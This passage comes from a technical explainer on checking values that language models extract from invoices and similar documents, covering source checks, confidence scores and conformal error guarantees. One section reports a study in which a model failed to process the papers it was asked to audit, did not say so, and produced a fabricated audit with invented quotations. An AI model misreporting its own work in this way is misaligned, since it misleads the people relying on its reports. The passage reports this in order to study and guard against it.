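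The test produced few fabrications for the gate to catch. Each bill came with a few short sentences of notes, which Claude Fable 5 had drafted and two of the researchers had edited, and a model is unlikely to invent a quotation when the whole text is that short.

### How many correct values a check discards

The balance can be quite different in longer documents. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal citations from Italian tax judgments and then searched each judgment for them. Their filter first looks for the citation's text. If that fails, it converts the extracted citation and those in the judgment to standard identifiers and compares them. If that also fails, it looks for the citation's number with the right year within 100 characters.

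Two tax-law experts checked the results for 50 judgments and found that 31 of the model's 264 citations were false. The filter removed 29 of the false citations and 7 of the 233 valid ones, reducing the share of false citations from 11.7% to 0.9%.

Much of the contrast with the billing test comes down to how often the model invents what the check looks for. Let *f* be the share of false values before the check, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *r* the share of correct values that it discards by mistake. Among all discarded values, the share that deserved it is

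*f* *d* / (*f* *d* + (1 − *f*) *r*).

Of the 36 Italian citations the filter discarded, 29 (81%) were made up. If a better model made up only 1% of its citations and the filter worked as before, that share would fall to 24%, and the rest of the discarded citations would be correct. As the extractor improves, a source check therefore blanks more correct values for each error it stops. The clinic should send the discarded values to a person together with the failed quotation, since many will only need confirming.

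### A real passage about the wrong thing

Both false citations that passed the Italian filter had a number and year that occurred in the judgment, but they named the wrong authority. The filter's third method accepts such citations because it compares only the number and the year.

A larger group of errors involved genuine text. Of the 31 false citations, 20 were supposed principles of law, and 12 of these were phrases that did occur in the judgment but were not legal principles. A text search would have passed all 12, just as it would pass a subtotal that a model reports as a purchase to fill up a list. To catch such errors, Piccioli and colleagues had the experts list 182 accepted principles. This works when the possible answers are few and known in advance, so the clinic could do the same for its suppliers but not for amounts.

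Amounts go wrong in this way quite often when models answer questions about company accounts. In one example from *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent had to describe how Walmart's operations outside the United States had performed. Every figure it used was real, but it looked up total income before tax instead of income from continuing operations, and it reported a fall of 8.9% when income had risen by 65.6%. Guan and colleagues used a single call to a language model to sort 190 such failures. The model put 145 of them under missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, but nobody checked its labels.

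Their own verifier discards any quotation that does not occur in the evidence or does not contain the number it should support, and abstains if a number is left without a quotation. It also compares periods, units and companies, using labels that a language model supplies. On a set of agents' answers, 76.7% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 56.4% for a language model acting as judge. On questions about filings to the US financial regulator, it accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. In these filings, unlike in scanned invoices, companies tag each figure with its meaning, period and unit in a form that software can read, so the verifier had much less to infer.

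Some systems omit the comparison. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a research assistant that rejects any number absent from its computed notes but doesn't check that a note is about the company in the question.

For a form or an invoice, the printed label next to a value can partly replace such tags. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes looking for an amount near an expected label, such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:", and scoring it lower if it appears elsewhere on the page. If the clinic's invoice also printed a previous balance of €620.00, this check would stop the model from returning that figure as the total. It would not have helped with the outdated Veterans Affairs contracts, where the superseded figure may well have had the correct label.

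### Values that match in too many places

Finding a value in the source is also weaker evidence when the value is short. The digit 2 occurs four times in the invoice number and the year on invoice 2291, so a search for an invented quantity of 2 would find a match before reaching the first line of goods. Matching only complete numbers helps, but it doesn't solve the problem on crowded pages. If a page contains 45 different two-digit numbers, a random two-digit guess has a one in two chance of matching one of them, compared with one in 2,000 for a random five-digit guess on a page with 45 different five-digit numbers.

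Requiring a longer quotation helps only if the software enforces the requirement. Hölter and colleagues point out that their gate accepts a single letter or digit as a quotation if it occurs in the notes. A designer can set a minimum length or require the quotation to include both the label and the value.

The alternative is to ask for an exact position on the page, which current systems do poorly. In the July ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues counted a field as grounded only if the value and its cited location were both correct. LlamaExtract scored 84.9% when it had to name the right page and 46.4% when it had to mark the right word. Datalab fell from 48.5% to 2.0%. The general-purpose models and coding agents returned no locations by default and scored zero. With only a page number, software can check that a 2 appears somewhere on the page but can't identify which 2 the model was citing.

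### Values that the document does not print

Some correct values appear nowhere in the document. If an invoice is dated 3 March 2026 and its terms are "payment within thirty days", the due date is 2 April, but a search of the invoice for that date will fail. A pipeline that discarded every value it couldn't find in the source would lose correct due dates from every supplier who states payment terms in days.

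The solution is to check the inputs against the source and let software do the calculation. The model returns the invoice date and the payment term, such as thirty days, each with its own quotation, and ordinary code adds them. On invoice 2291, "payment terms as agreed" contains no number of days, so the code has nothing to add and correctly leaves the due date null.

*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labour to check mortgage application documents at BMO, a Canadian bank. For a rule that involves arithmetic, the model writes only the formula. A program such as a Python interpreter computes it, and a second model call checks that the formula fits the rule. Removing this step raised the failure rate on the harder arithmetic rules from 7% to 56%. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Newer models may calculate more reliably, but writing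 out the formula also lets a reviewer inspect it.

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the inputs are wrong. Guan and colleagues classified 190 failures, and only 2 were errors of calculation, sign or accounting identity.

Units and formats need similar care. Wu and colleagues convert 637.7 m/s² to 65 times the acceleration of gravity, rounding to the precision of the original because the unrounded 65.005 would look like a different value. Their software never fills in a missing unit. Dates can be ambiguous even when the quotation is perfect. "03/04/2026" supports both 3 April and 4 March, and only the supplier's country or another date on the page can resolve the ambiguity.

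Any processing after the source check can also invalidate its result. *Fin_Agent at FinEval 2026* (2026) describes an example in a system that answers financial questions. A step that shortened answers to a word limit deleted the required evidence label from six of them and introduced a misquotation. The system's validator detected these faults but only flagged them, so the answers were still sent out. The clinic should run its check on the final record, just before posting, and block posting if the check fails.

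### Checks that need no model

A document often contains enough redundancy to expose an error without any judgment about language. Suppose that invoice 2291 lists three items at €960.00, €540.00 and €340.00, with tax included, and that text recognition turns the smudged total of €1,840.00 into €1,340.00. The model returns €1,340.00 and quotes "Total €1,340.00". The software finds these words in the recognised text, next to the right label, and the source check passes. Then the software adds up the items:

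960.00 + 540.00 + 340.00 = 1,840.00.

The sum differs from the extracted total by €500.00, so the pipeline withholds the total and sends it to a person.

The software shouldn't write in €1,840.00, because the sum can't show which number is wrong. The invoice might include a €500.00 discount that the model missed, in which case the clinic owes €1,340.00. The supplier may also have added up the items incorrectly, and then even an accurate reading would fail the check.

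Checking that the items add up to the total also catches some padding. If a model lists a receipt's subtotal and grand total as purchases, the items add up to about three times the amount paid. But a model could invent items that add up perfectly, for example on an invoice that prints only a total. Exposing those requires searching the source for each item, so both checks are needed.

Bank statements, which lenders read in large numbers, allow a stronger version. Each line must satisfy

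new balance = old balance + money in − money out.

If an account holds €4,200 and a payment of €1,150 leaves €3,050, the next row has to start from €3,050. When the extractor skips a row, the balances stop adding up at the following row, and the difference equals the missing amount. The check therefore finds omissions and shows the reviewer where to look.

An international bank account number (IBAN) includes two check digits that let software detect errors. The software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers and divides the result by 97, which must leave a remainder of 1. Misreading one digit changes the number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten. Since 97 is prime, it never divides such a difference evenly, so the test catches every error of this type. A randomly invented number has about a one in 97 chance of passing, and passing doesn't show who owns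 the account.

A rule that an invoice can't be due before its own date is much weaker, because it accepts the invented 2 April and thousands of other dates.

### Errors that the value and the source share

The misread total passed the source check because the model and the checking software used the same OCR text, which already contained the error. The same problem can occur when both rely on a faulty hidden text layer in a PDF.

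A vision model that reads the page image directly makes the comparison more independent, but the check can then reject correct values. For example, if the model correctly reads €1,840.00 but the recognised text contains €1,340.00, the search rejects the model's value. Such a disagreement is useful because it shows that somebody should look at the page. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programs may misread the same smudge.

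Checking values against an outside record is better still. Wu and colleagues compared the extracted test conditions with files exported from the measuring equipment, which did not depend on the written records. They also checked units, quotations and physical plausibility, and compared the outputs of two language models. All 20 configurations that the models produced led to the same test decisions as the reference. The checks stopped all 17 errors in values that the calculation used, 16 of which would otherwise have gone through. The researchers had planted some of the 17. These figures come from a single test campaign, and the researchers had developed the method on data from it. For the clinic, the outside record would be a purchase order or a delivery record, and for the VA contracts it was USASpending.

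### Omissions and a second model

A quotation check can't find a value that the extractor left out, because a null has no passage to search for. In the Italian pipeline, the filter made the citations reliable, but the model had recovered only 70% of the legal issues that one expert identified and 82% of those that the other did. Wu and colleagues compare two models' answers mainly to find such omissions. If one model returns a value and the other returns a null, the second may have missed it. The comparison can't detect a value that both models miss.

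A team might instead ask a second model to check the finished record for mistakes. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro finds errors planted in academic papers. The planted errors in each paper were a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

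| Documents | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of 3 and 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the largest test, the model failed to process the papers but did not report this. Its fabricated audit looked exactly like a real one, with complete tables, page numbers, supposed quotations and reasons. It also listed absurd phrases, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", that occur in none of the documents.

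The number of documents may not be the cause. Parekh and colleagues gave the model web addresses and asked it to fetch the papers, so it may never have received the text of some of them. A batch of 7 papers also went fairly well while batches of 8 failed almost completely, which suggests that something other than batch size changed. The researchers used one model, on its free tier, and scored a single run, so the study can't show how often current models do this. It does show that an auditor's report needs the same checks as an extractor's output.

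Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the source for every finding before anyone accepts it. This would have caught the fabricated telepathic squirrel, because it is easy to test whether certain words appear in a document. It would not have found the 140 planted errors that the model missed. Even in the small tests, the model missed half of the reversed claims, which are much more like real mistakes than absurd errors such as the dolphin choir.

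## Which signals show that an extracted value is probably wrong?

A source check lets some wrong values through, such as the misread total of €1,340.00 on the clinic's invoice. To find such errors, a pipeline can give each value a confidence score, meant to rank or estimate how likely the value is to be correct, and send the lowest-scoring fields to a person. The score can draw on the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, repeated answers or the page itself. Each signal misses some kinds of error. Combining them works much better, but mainly on documents like those used to build the score.

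### Three ways to measure a score

Suppose that the pipeline returns these five values for invoice 2291, including the misread total and the invented due date:

| Field | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 0.95 | Yes |
| Invoice number | 0.90 | Yes |
| Due date | 0.85 | No |
| Invoice date | 0.80 | Yes |
| Total | 0.60 | No |

Researchers usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score ranks correct values above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong values make six pairs, and the correct value scores higher in all of them except one, where the invoice date scores below the invented due date. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give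 1.

AUROC ignores the size of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. Calibration is about size: of the values with scores near 0.9, about 90% should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts fields into groups with similar scores, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct values, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Say that 60 fields have an average score of 0.95 and 54 of them (90%) are correct, while another 40 have an average of 0.70 and 20 of them (50%) are correct. Then

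ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a score useful. If 73% of all fields are correct, giving every field a score of 0.73 produces an ECE of zero, but reviewers can't tell which fields to check because all the scores are the same.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) most closely matches the clinic's decision. It is the average selective risk as fields are accepted one at a time, from the highest score down. For the five fields, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which gives an AURC of about 0.20. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking of these fields would give 0.13, because two of the five values are wrong. AURCs from extractors with different accuracy therefore can't be compared directly.

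### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest confidence score is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of a value. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this average on 267 fields from real invoices and found an AUROC of 0.705.

The average token probability can hide a single doubtful token. If a total takes five tokens and the model gives four of them a probability of 99% and the fifth, a smudged digit, 55%, the average is still 90%. The minimum would reveal the doubtful digit, but some errors don't produce a low probability for any token. If the recognition software has already misread an 8 as a 3, a model that reads its text will copy the 3 with near certainty. With constrained decoding, a schema that allows only dates can raise a date's probability from 10% to 100%, so the score also depends on whether the provider reports the probability before or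 after applying the constraint.

Many providers don't report token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026) note in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that Anthropic's models don't expose them, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't at the time of the paper's tests. For the models that did, the average token probability identified errors well in some cases and poorly in others.

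Any model can output a confidence in words or numbers, but this stated confidence is no more reliable. In Kumar's test, a self-assessment from 0 to 100 had an AUROC of 0.692. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.550 and 0.736 for two newer models on three sets of business documents. For one broadcasting confirmation issued on 07/21/2020, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned 08/06/2020 as the issue date with a stated confidence of 99.5%. That was the print date in the page footer.

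A possible reason is that the model's stated confidence has little connection to how it reached its answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on small vision models from the Qwen3-VL family, mainly with mathematics problems. The base model sometimes wrote "wait" or "let me recheck" while reasoning. Its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of these cases, and it did not generally fall. Hiding up to three quarters of the reasoning lowered the confidence modestly, but hiding all of it raised the confidence again.

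Yang and colleagues also tested a version that other researchers had trained to state better-calibrated confidence. It reacted even less when Yang's team replaced parts of its reasoning, although a larger model trained the same way had an ECE of only 0.081. They point out that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without examining the particular answer. They didn't test document extraction, so we don't know whether this applies to invoices.

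### Why consistent errors defeat repeated sampling

A pipeline can also run the same extraction several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often the answers agree. This works if the answers vary, for example if a smudge leads the model to return €1,840 three times and €1,340 twice.

But agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. If the model assumes thirty-day terms 98% of the time, the chance that all five samples give 2 April is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. When they do, the invented due date gets the same top score as the correctly read supplier name, and more samples won't separate them.

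*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well disagreement between repeated answers detects errors on general-knowledge questions. The study took 15 extra samples per question and separated the errors that varied from those that stayed the same every time. A standard measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant ones, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones. The study used old versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, which answered from memory, but a model that always extracts the footer date by mistake would also show no disagreement.

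The results for documents are consistent with this. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.744 in Kumar's test and between 0.544 and 0.728 in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Jin and colleagues attribute the weak results to errors that recur in every sample. Five samples also produce only a few distinct scores, so the clinic couldn't adjust its threshold finely.

Asking a different model can help if the two models make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the errors of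 more accurate models overlapped more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an overlap of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

The question format may explain part of the difference, since two models with only three wrong options to choose from will often pick the same one. Similarly, if an invoice prints several dates, both models may take the most prominent one, but they are less likely to invent the same invoice number.

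Accepting only the fields on which two models agree still reduces errors when some of their mistakes overlap. Suppose that each model is right on 90 of 100 fields. Both are right on 85 and both are wrong on 5, and on 3 of those 5 they return the same wrong value. They then agree on 88 fields, including the 3 wrong ones that this check can't catch, so the error rate falls from 10% for either model alone to 3.4% for the accepted fields.

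A second model can also judge a value instead of extracting it again. Goh and Mueller, who work for the software company Cleanlab, built CONSTRUCT to do this. It sends the document and the finished record to a model in five parallel calls with different instructions, such as scoring each field or listing the fields that look wrong, and averages the results. The instructions also include penalising nulls where the document has a value. CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than simpler judging methods on all four of their datasets. It uses no information about image quality or layout.

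### Legibility and position

Text-recognition software usually reports a confidence score for each word, and a program can measure how sharp the image is around a value. These signals don't depend on the language model, so they can flag a smudged total even when the model reports full confidence in it. They can't detect that a clearly printed value belongs to another field, as with the date in the footer of the broadcasting confirmation.

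Position can catch that error. Jin and colleagues look for a label next to each value, preferably to its left on the same line and otherwise above it, and express the distance in units of the label's height:

*z* = (centre of value − centre of label) / height of label.

If the word "Total" is 10 pixels high and the centre of the amount lies 80 pixels to its right, the horizontal part of *z* is 8. Scanning the page at twice the resolution doubles both distances and leaves *z* unchanged.

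The system then searches earlier documents for the 50 pages with the most similar layout, comparing only where text appears on a 32-by-32 grid. It calculates how likely the field is to be at this position, giving more weight to the closest matches. The footer date was far from where issue dates normally appear, and the complete system, which also uses other signals, gave it a score of 0.083. The correct date, which another model had found, scored 0.943.

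A value's position on the page can't reveal a misread digit, because the digit is in the right place. Position is also the weakest signal when the system has never seen a supplier's layout. The system then has to use the field's average position across all layouts, so a correct total in an unusual corner can look suspicious.

### The two readings in ExtractConf

Kumar, of the financial software company Perfios, published ExtractConf in June 2026. It combines these signals with a comparison of the same model's two readings of a document. The Hunter prompt asks for the value of each field in a fixed list. The Mapper prompt asks the model to scan the whole page and list the most noticeable values it finds for those fields.

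The two prompts should fail in different ways. A model pushed to fill every field (Hunter) tends to invent missing values, while a model asked to list what stands out (Mapper) tends to overlook small print. For invoice 2291, Hunter might return 2 April as the due date while Mapper lists only the four values on the page, none of which is a due date. That disagreement would make the date suspect. The comparison misses an error when both prompts produce it, for instance when both take a prominent previous balance for the total.

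From the two readings and the page, the software calculates 40 features:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 14 | Average, minimum and spread for each reading |
| Recognised text | 12 | Recognition confidence, whether the value occurs in the text, how much text resembles it |
| Agreement | 2 | Whether the two values are identical, and how similar they are |
| Location | 7 | Distance between the areas the two readings used, sharpness of each area |
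| Field type | 5 | Number, date, code, short text, free text |

A classifier made of many decision trees combines these features into one score. Kumar used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to extract 1,339 fields from DocILE, a collection of real invoices, then trained the classifier on 1,072 of the fields and tested it on the remaining 267. GPT-4o had extracted about 73% of the test fields correctly.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | AURC |
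|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.146 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| Trained on token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.076 |
| Trained on location | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Trained on agreement of the two readings | 0.828 | 0.207 | 0.102 |
| Trained on recognised text | 0.896 | 0.197 | 0.079 |
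| Trained on everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.184 | 0.065 |
| Trained on all 40 features | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.043 |
| All features, recalibrated | 0.928 | 0.048 | 0.042 |

The five samples show why ranking and calibration need separate measures. They had a much lower ECE than the full classifier did before recalibration, but they ranked the fields far worse. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy, corrected the classifier's ECE without changing its AUROC.

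Also, only part of the rise in AUROC from 0.705 to 0.928 comes from the additional signals. The methods in the first three rows use a single number without training, while the others learned from labelled invoices in the same collection. Training on token probabilities and field type alone raised the AUROC to 0.880. A clinic that can't label a thousand of its own fields should not expect to reproduce that improvement.

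Adding Mapper raised the AUROC by only 1.7 points, to 0.928. The test had about 71 wrong values, so the margin of error on that score is roughly three points either way by a standard formula, and the benefit of the second reading is uncertain. Kumar also reports that adding Mapper cut AURC by a third, from 0.065 to 0.043, but 0.043 looks too low. Even a perfect ranking of these fields would have an AURC of about 0.039, and an AUROC of 0.928 implies an AURC of at least 0.05 under the usual definition.

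Another headline number, Kumar's 99.1% accuracy when ExtractConf accepts 80% of the fields, is impossible as stated. If 73.3 of every 100 fields are correct and the pipeline accepts 80, at most 73.3 of those 80, or 91.6%, can be correct. The abstract attributes the same 99.1% to the "top confidence band", which may be a smaller group of fields.

Kumar concludes that the documents cause most extraction errors and the model causes few. The main evidence is that signals from the recognised text were the best single group. But according to the paper's feature list, the two most influential features measure how much of the recognised text near the value closely resembles it. That is closer to checking the value against its source than to testing whether the page is legible.

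On 828 fields from CORD, a collection of shop receipts, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.858 without retraining, but its ECE rose to 0.237. Recalibration lowered the ECE to 0.025. Kumar calls this result "zero-shot", which normally means the system received no examples from the new collection, but the recalibration used correctness labels from the receipts.

### Perception, layout and validation at a bank

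Jin and colleagues at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, published their system in September 2026. It uses 34 features in three groups. The 11 perception features cover legibility, the match with the recognised text, easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and the model's stated confidence. Another 15 features describe the layout. The 8 validation features include formats, checksums, sums and whether a second model returned the same value.

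The tests used invoices from DocILE, synthetic invoices from the FATURA collection and advertising orders from VRDU, another public collection. Each table cell gives the AUROC for Qwen3.6-27B and then for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Signal | DocILE | FATURA | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.728 / 0.660 | 0.605 / 0.544 | 0.629 / 0.560 |
| Stated confidence | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.597 / 0.550 |
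| Three groups combined | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.921 / 0.934 |

The gain is large for both models, and the test covers far more fields than Kumar's, with about 1,700 to 5,100 for each combination of model and collection. The near-perfect result on FATURA is weaker evidence of performance on real invoices, because FATURA's synthetic pages have clean, regular layouts. The AUROC on DocILE is slightly below ExtractConf's 0.928, but the two studies used different fields and extractors, so the numbers don't show which system is better.

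Layout features accounted for 49% of the influence on the combined score and perception features for 39%. The most influential single feature was the number of similar earlier pages the system had found. The model's stated confidence ranked in the middle. Format and arithmetic rules added little, because the wrong values were mostly well formed and the documents contained no account numbers with check digits. Agreement with a second model was more useful. When the two models disagreed, the system could keep the value with the higher score.

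These scores also let the system accept far more fields. The thresholds were meant to keep errors to at most 10% of accepted fields. With stated confidence, at most 7% of the fields in any collection passed, compared with 49% to 72% with the full two-model system.

All these results come from familiar kinds of document. Jin and colleagues retrained the classifier for each collection and built the index of earlier layouts from the same collection. They didn't train the system on one collection and test it on another. They expect new layouts to be rare at a bank, where the same forms and business partners recur, and to become familiar after a few documents. This is plausible for a bank's daily work but less reassuring for a clinic that has just changed suppliers.

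### How a score fares on unfamiliar forms

*VERDICT* (October 2026), by Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues at the technology company Quantiphi, is a direct test on unfamiliar documents. The researchers left the extractor, Gemini 3 Flash, unchanged. They passed its values and the page image to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small openly available vision model, which marked where each value came from. A separate small network then estimated the probability that the value was correct and the probability that the marked place was correct.

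The network's inputs included the vision model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Providers of closed models don't release these, but here they came from the small model, so the method works with any extractor. The other inputs were token probabilities, image features of the marked area, and whether the recognised text there matched the value.

Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the network on over 75,000 labelled fields from two collections, DocILE and KVP10k. They then tested it on other documents from those collections and on two sets of forms from outside them: shareholder notices from Form-NLU and registration forms for foreign agents from VRDU. The last two columns describe the fields with a score of at least 0.90.

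| Documents | Correct overall (%) | AUROC | Correct among accepted (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60.0 | 0.940 | 94.5 | 45 |
| Shareholder notices | 77.2 | 0.611 | 81.9 | 34 |
| Registration forms | 86.4 | 0.783 | 97.7 | 16 |

On the shareholder notices, the score was little better than chance. At a threshold of 0.90, no more than about 10% of the accepted values should be wrong, but 18% were. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 slightly lowered the accuracy of the accepted values, from 83.5% to 81.9%. On the registration forms, the score was too low for most correct values. This is a safer failure because the pipeline would accept few errors, but it would send 84% of the fields to a person.

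Token probabilities transferred even worse. The AUROC on the shareholder notices was 0.531 for a network trained only on these probabilities and on whether the extractor had returned a null or the marked area was empty. It was 0.451, worse than random, when the vision model had not yet been trained to locate values. The pattern was the same when the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, so the poor transfer comes more from the change of documents than from the choice of extractor.

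Harikrishnan and colleagues also tested a simpler method, a network trained without the vision model on nine numbers from text matching, such as how often a value occurs on the page. It did better than VERDICT on some measures. At a threshold of 0.50 on the shareholder notices, it accepted 87% of the fields, and 84.6% of those were correct. VERDICT accepted 74%, and 81.7% of those were correct. These printed forms suit text matching because their values usually appear exactly as the extractor returns them.

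The activations still contained useful information about the new forms, but the network had been trained to interpret activations using other documents. For the location score on the shareholder notices, one simple model had an AUROC of 0.493 when trained on the familiar documents and 0.911 when trained on labels from the notices. Continuing VERDICT's training with about 120 labelled fields from the new forms raised its AUROC for locations from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registration forms.

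For the values themselves, the same remedy worked on only one of the two sets. The AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the shareholder notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the registration forms, where it was still below its starting value after 358 labelled fields. One likely reason is that the extractor was right on 86% of these fields, so a sample of 124 would contain only about 17 wrong values to learn from.

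### Testing a score where the clinic will use it

A system can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. Before its extra training, the vision model located only 1.9% of the values on the shareholder notices correctly. VERDICT gave almost all these locations a low score, so it achieved an excellent AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006. But at a threshold of 0.50, it accepted only 1% of the fields. Measuring coverage on the clinic's own invoices would reveal this problem.

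Results for all fields combined can also hide poor performance on particular fields. VERDICT's value scores had a lower AUROC for fields that resemble another field in the same schema, such as two dates or two names, than for other fields. The gap was 0.050 to 0.133 across all six comparisons. Kumar similarly found good calibration for numbers but overconfidence for free text. The clinic's invoice date and due date are such a pair, so a threshold that works for totals may be too lenient for them.

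*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a working invoice pipeline that typically sends a document to a person when its confidence score falls below a threshold set between 80% and 90%. Agreement between models raises the score, and passing an arithmetic check, such as subtotal plus tax equalling the total, raises it to near certainty. Passing the check is reasonable evidence that no digit was misread, but an outdated version of an invoice will also pass because its figures add up too.

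If the clinic accepts whole invoices, it also needs a score for the whole record. In one of Goh and Mueller's tests, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the documents entirely right. An ordinary average of the field scores would hide a single bad field, so CONSTRUCT uses the harmonic mean in part of its calculation. For *n* fields with scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, this is

*n* / (1/*S*₁ + … + 1/*S*ₙ).

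If four of the clinic's fields score 0.98 and the due date scores 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.36.

Even a score that passes all these tests may not detect invented values. Harikrishnan and colleagues write that fabrication was too rare in their data to study, so VERDICT's results mostly reflect other errors. To find out whether a score would catch the invented due date of 2 April, the clinic has to test it on enough invoices without a due date and measure its performance on those separately.

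## Can a pipeline guarantee the error rate of what it accepts unreviewed?

Suppose the dental clinic wants at most 10% of the values it posts without review to be wrong. Accepting every field with a score of 0.90 or more won't ensure this, because scores can be too high. The clinic can instead have someone check a sample of fields, called a calibration set, against the documents, then choose a threshold that keeps errors in the sample low enough. Statistical theory can turn the result into a guarantee about future fields, whatever model or score the pipeline uses, but only if those fields resemble the sample. In a test on shop receipts, meeting the strictest form of the guarantee meant sending almost everything to reviewers.

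### The add-one rule

Say that the clinic's calibration set has 400 fields, with these counts at four possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Add-one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 7 | 6.6% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 15 | 8.0% |
| 0.70 | 260 | 27 | 10.7% |

At 0.80, 15 of the 200 accepted fields are wrong, or 7.5%. That describes fields that someone has already checked, while the clinic wants to know about the next one. The add-one rule counts the next field as an error in advance:

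(15 + 1) / (200 + 1) = 16/201 = 8.0%.

The rule then picks the lowest threshold whose estimate is within the limit, since a lower threshold accepts more fields. Here it picks 0.80.

The justification is a symmetry argument. Assume the checked fields and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the next field is also accepted, it is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its chance of being wrong is the share of wrong fields among them. That share can't exceed 16/201, although the clinic doesn't know its exact value.

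This argument treats the threshold as fixed, but the clinic chooses it after seeing the counts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Risk Control* that the rule still works if raising the threshold can never increase the measured loss. The share of all fields that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition, because a higher threshold never adds accepted fields. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields, can increase. If 2 of 20 accepted fields are wrong and a higher threshold drops 5 correct ones, it rises from 10% to 13%. The paper shows that for losses that can rise in this way, the rule can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

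With a reasonable score, the excess is usually small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives a correction that depends on how much removing one item from the sample moves the chosen threshold. In a test with 1,000 labelled photographs, the correction was 0.6 percentage points. Even without it, a threshold based on the raw error rate missed its 90% accuracy target only slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the excess shrinks as the calibration set grows and rises only slowly with the number of thresholds tried.

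A vendor could truthfully advertise that the 0.70 threshold meets a 10% limit, because the add-one estimate of errors as a share of all fields is only 28/401, or 7.0%. That share is also easier to guarantee than selective risk, which divides by the number of accepted items. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that this number is itself random.

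### An average guarantee and a certificate

Even where the proof applies in full, the add-one rule limits only the average error rate. The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) averages over possible calibration sets as well as future items. If a hundred clinics receive the same kinds of invoices and each checks 400 of its own fields, the rule keeps the average of their error rates at or below 10%, but half of the clinics could be above 10%. Each clinic has only one calibration set, so it can't tell whether its own rate is above 10%.

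A certificate limits the chance that a clinic's true error rate is higher than it chose to allow. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) defines it with two numbers that the user chooses in advance, a limit α on the error rate and a limit δ on the probability of exceeding α. If both are 10%, at most about ten of the hundred clinics will have a true error rate above 10%.

To certify a threshold, their method assumes that its true error rate is at the limit and asks how often a sample would then look as good as the one observed. If *a* fields are accepted and *w* of them are wrong, this probability is

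*P* = Σ C(*a*, *k*) α^*k* (1 − α)^(*a* − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *w*,

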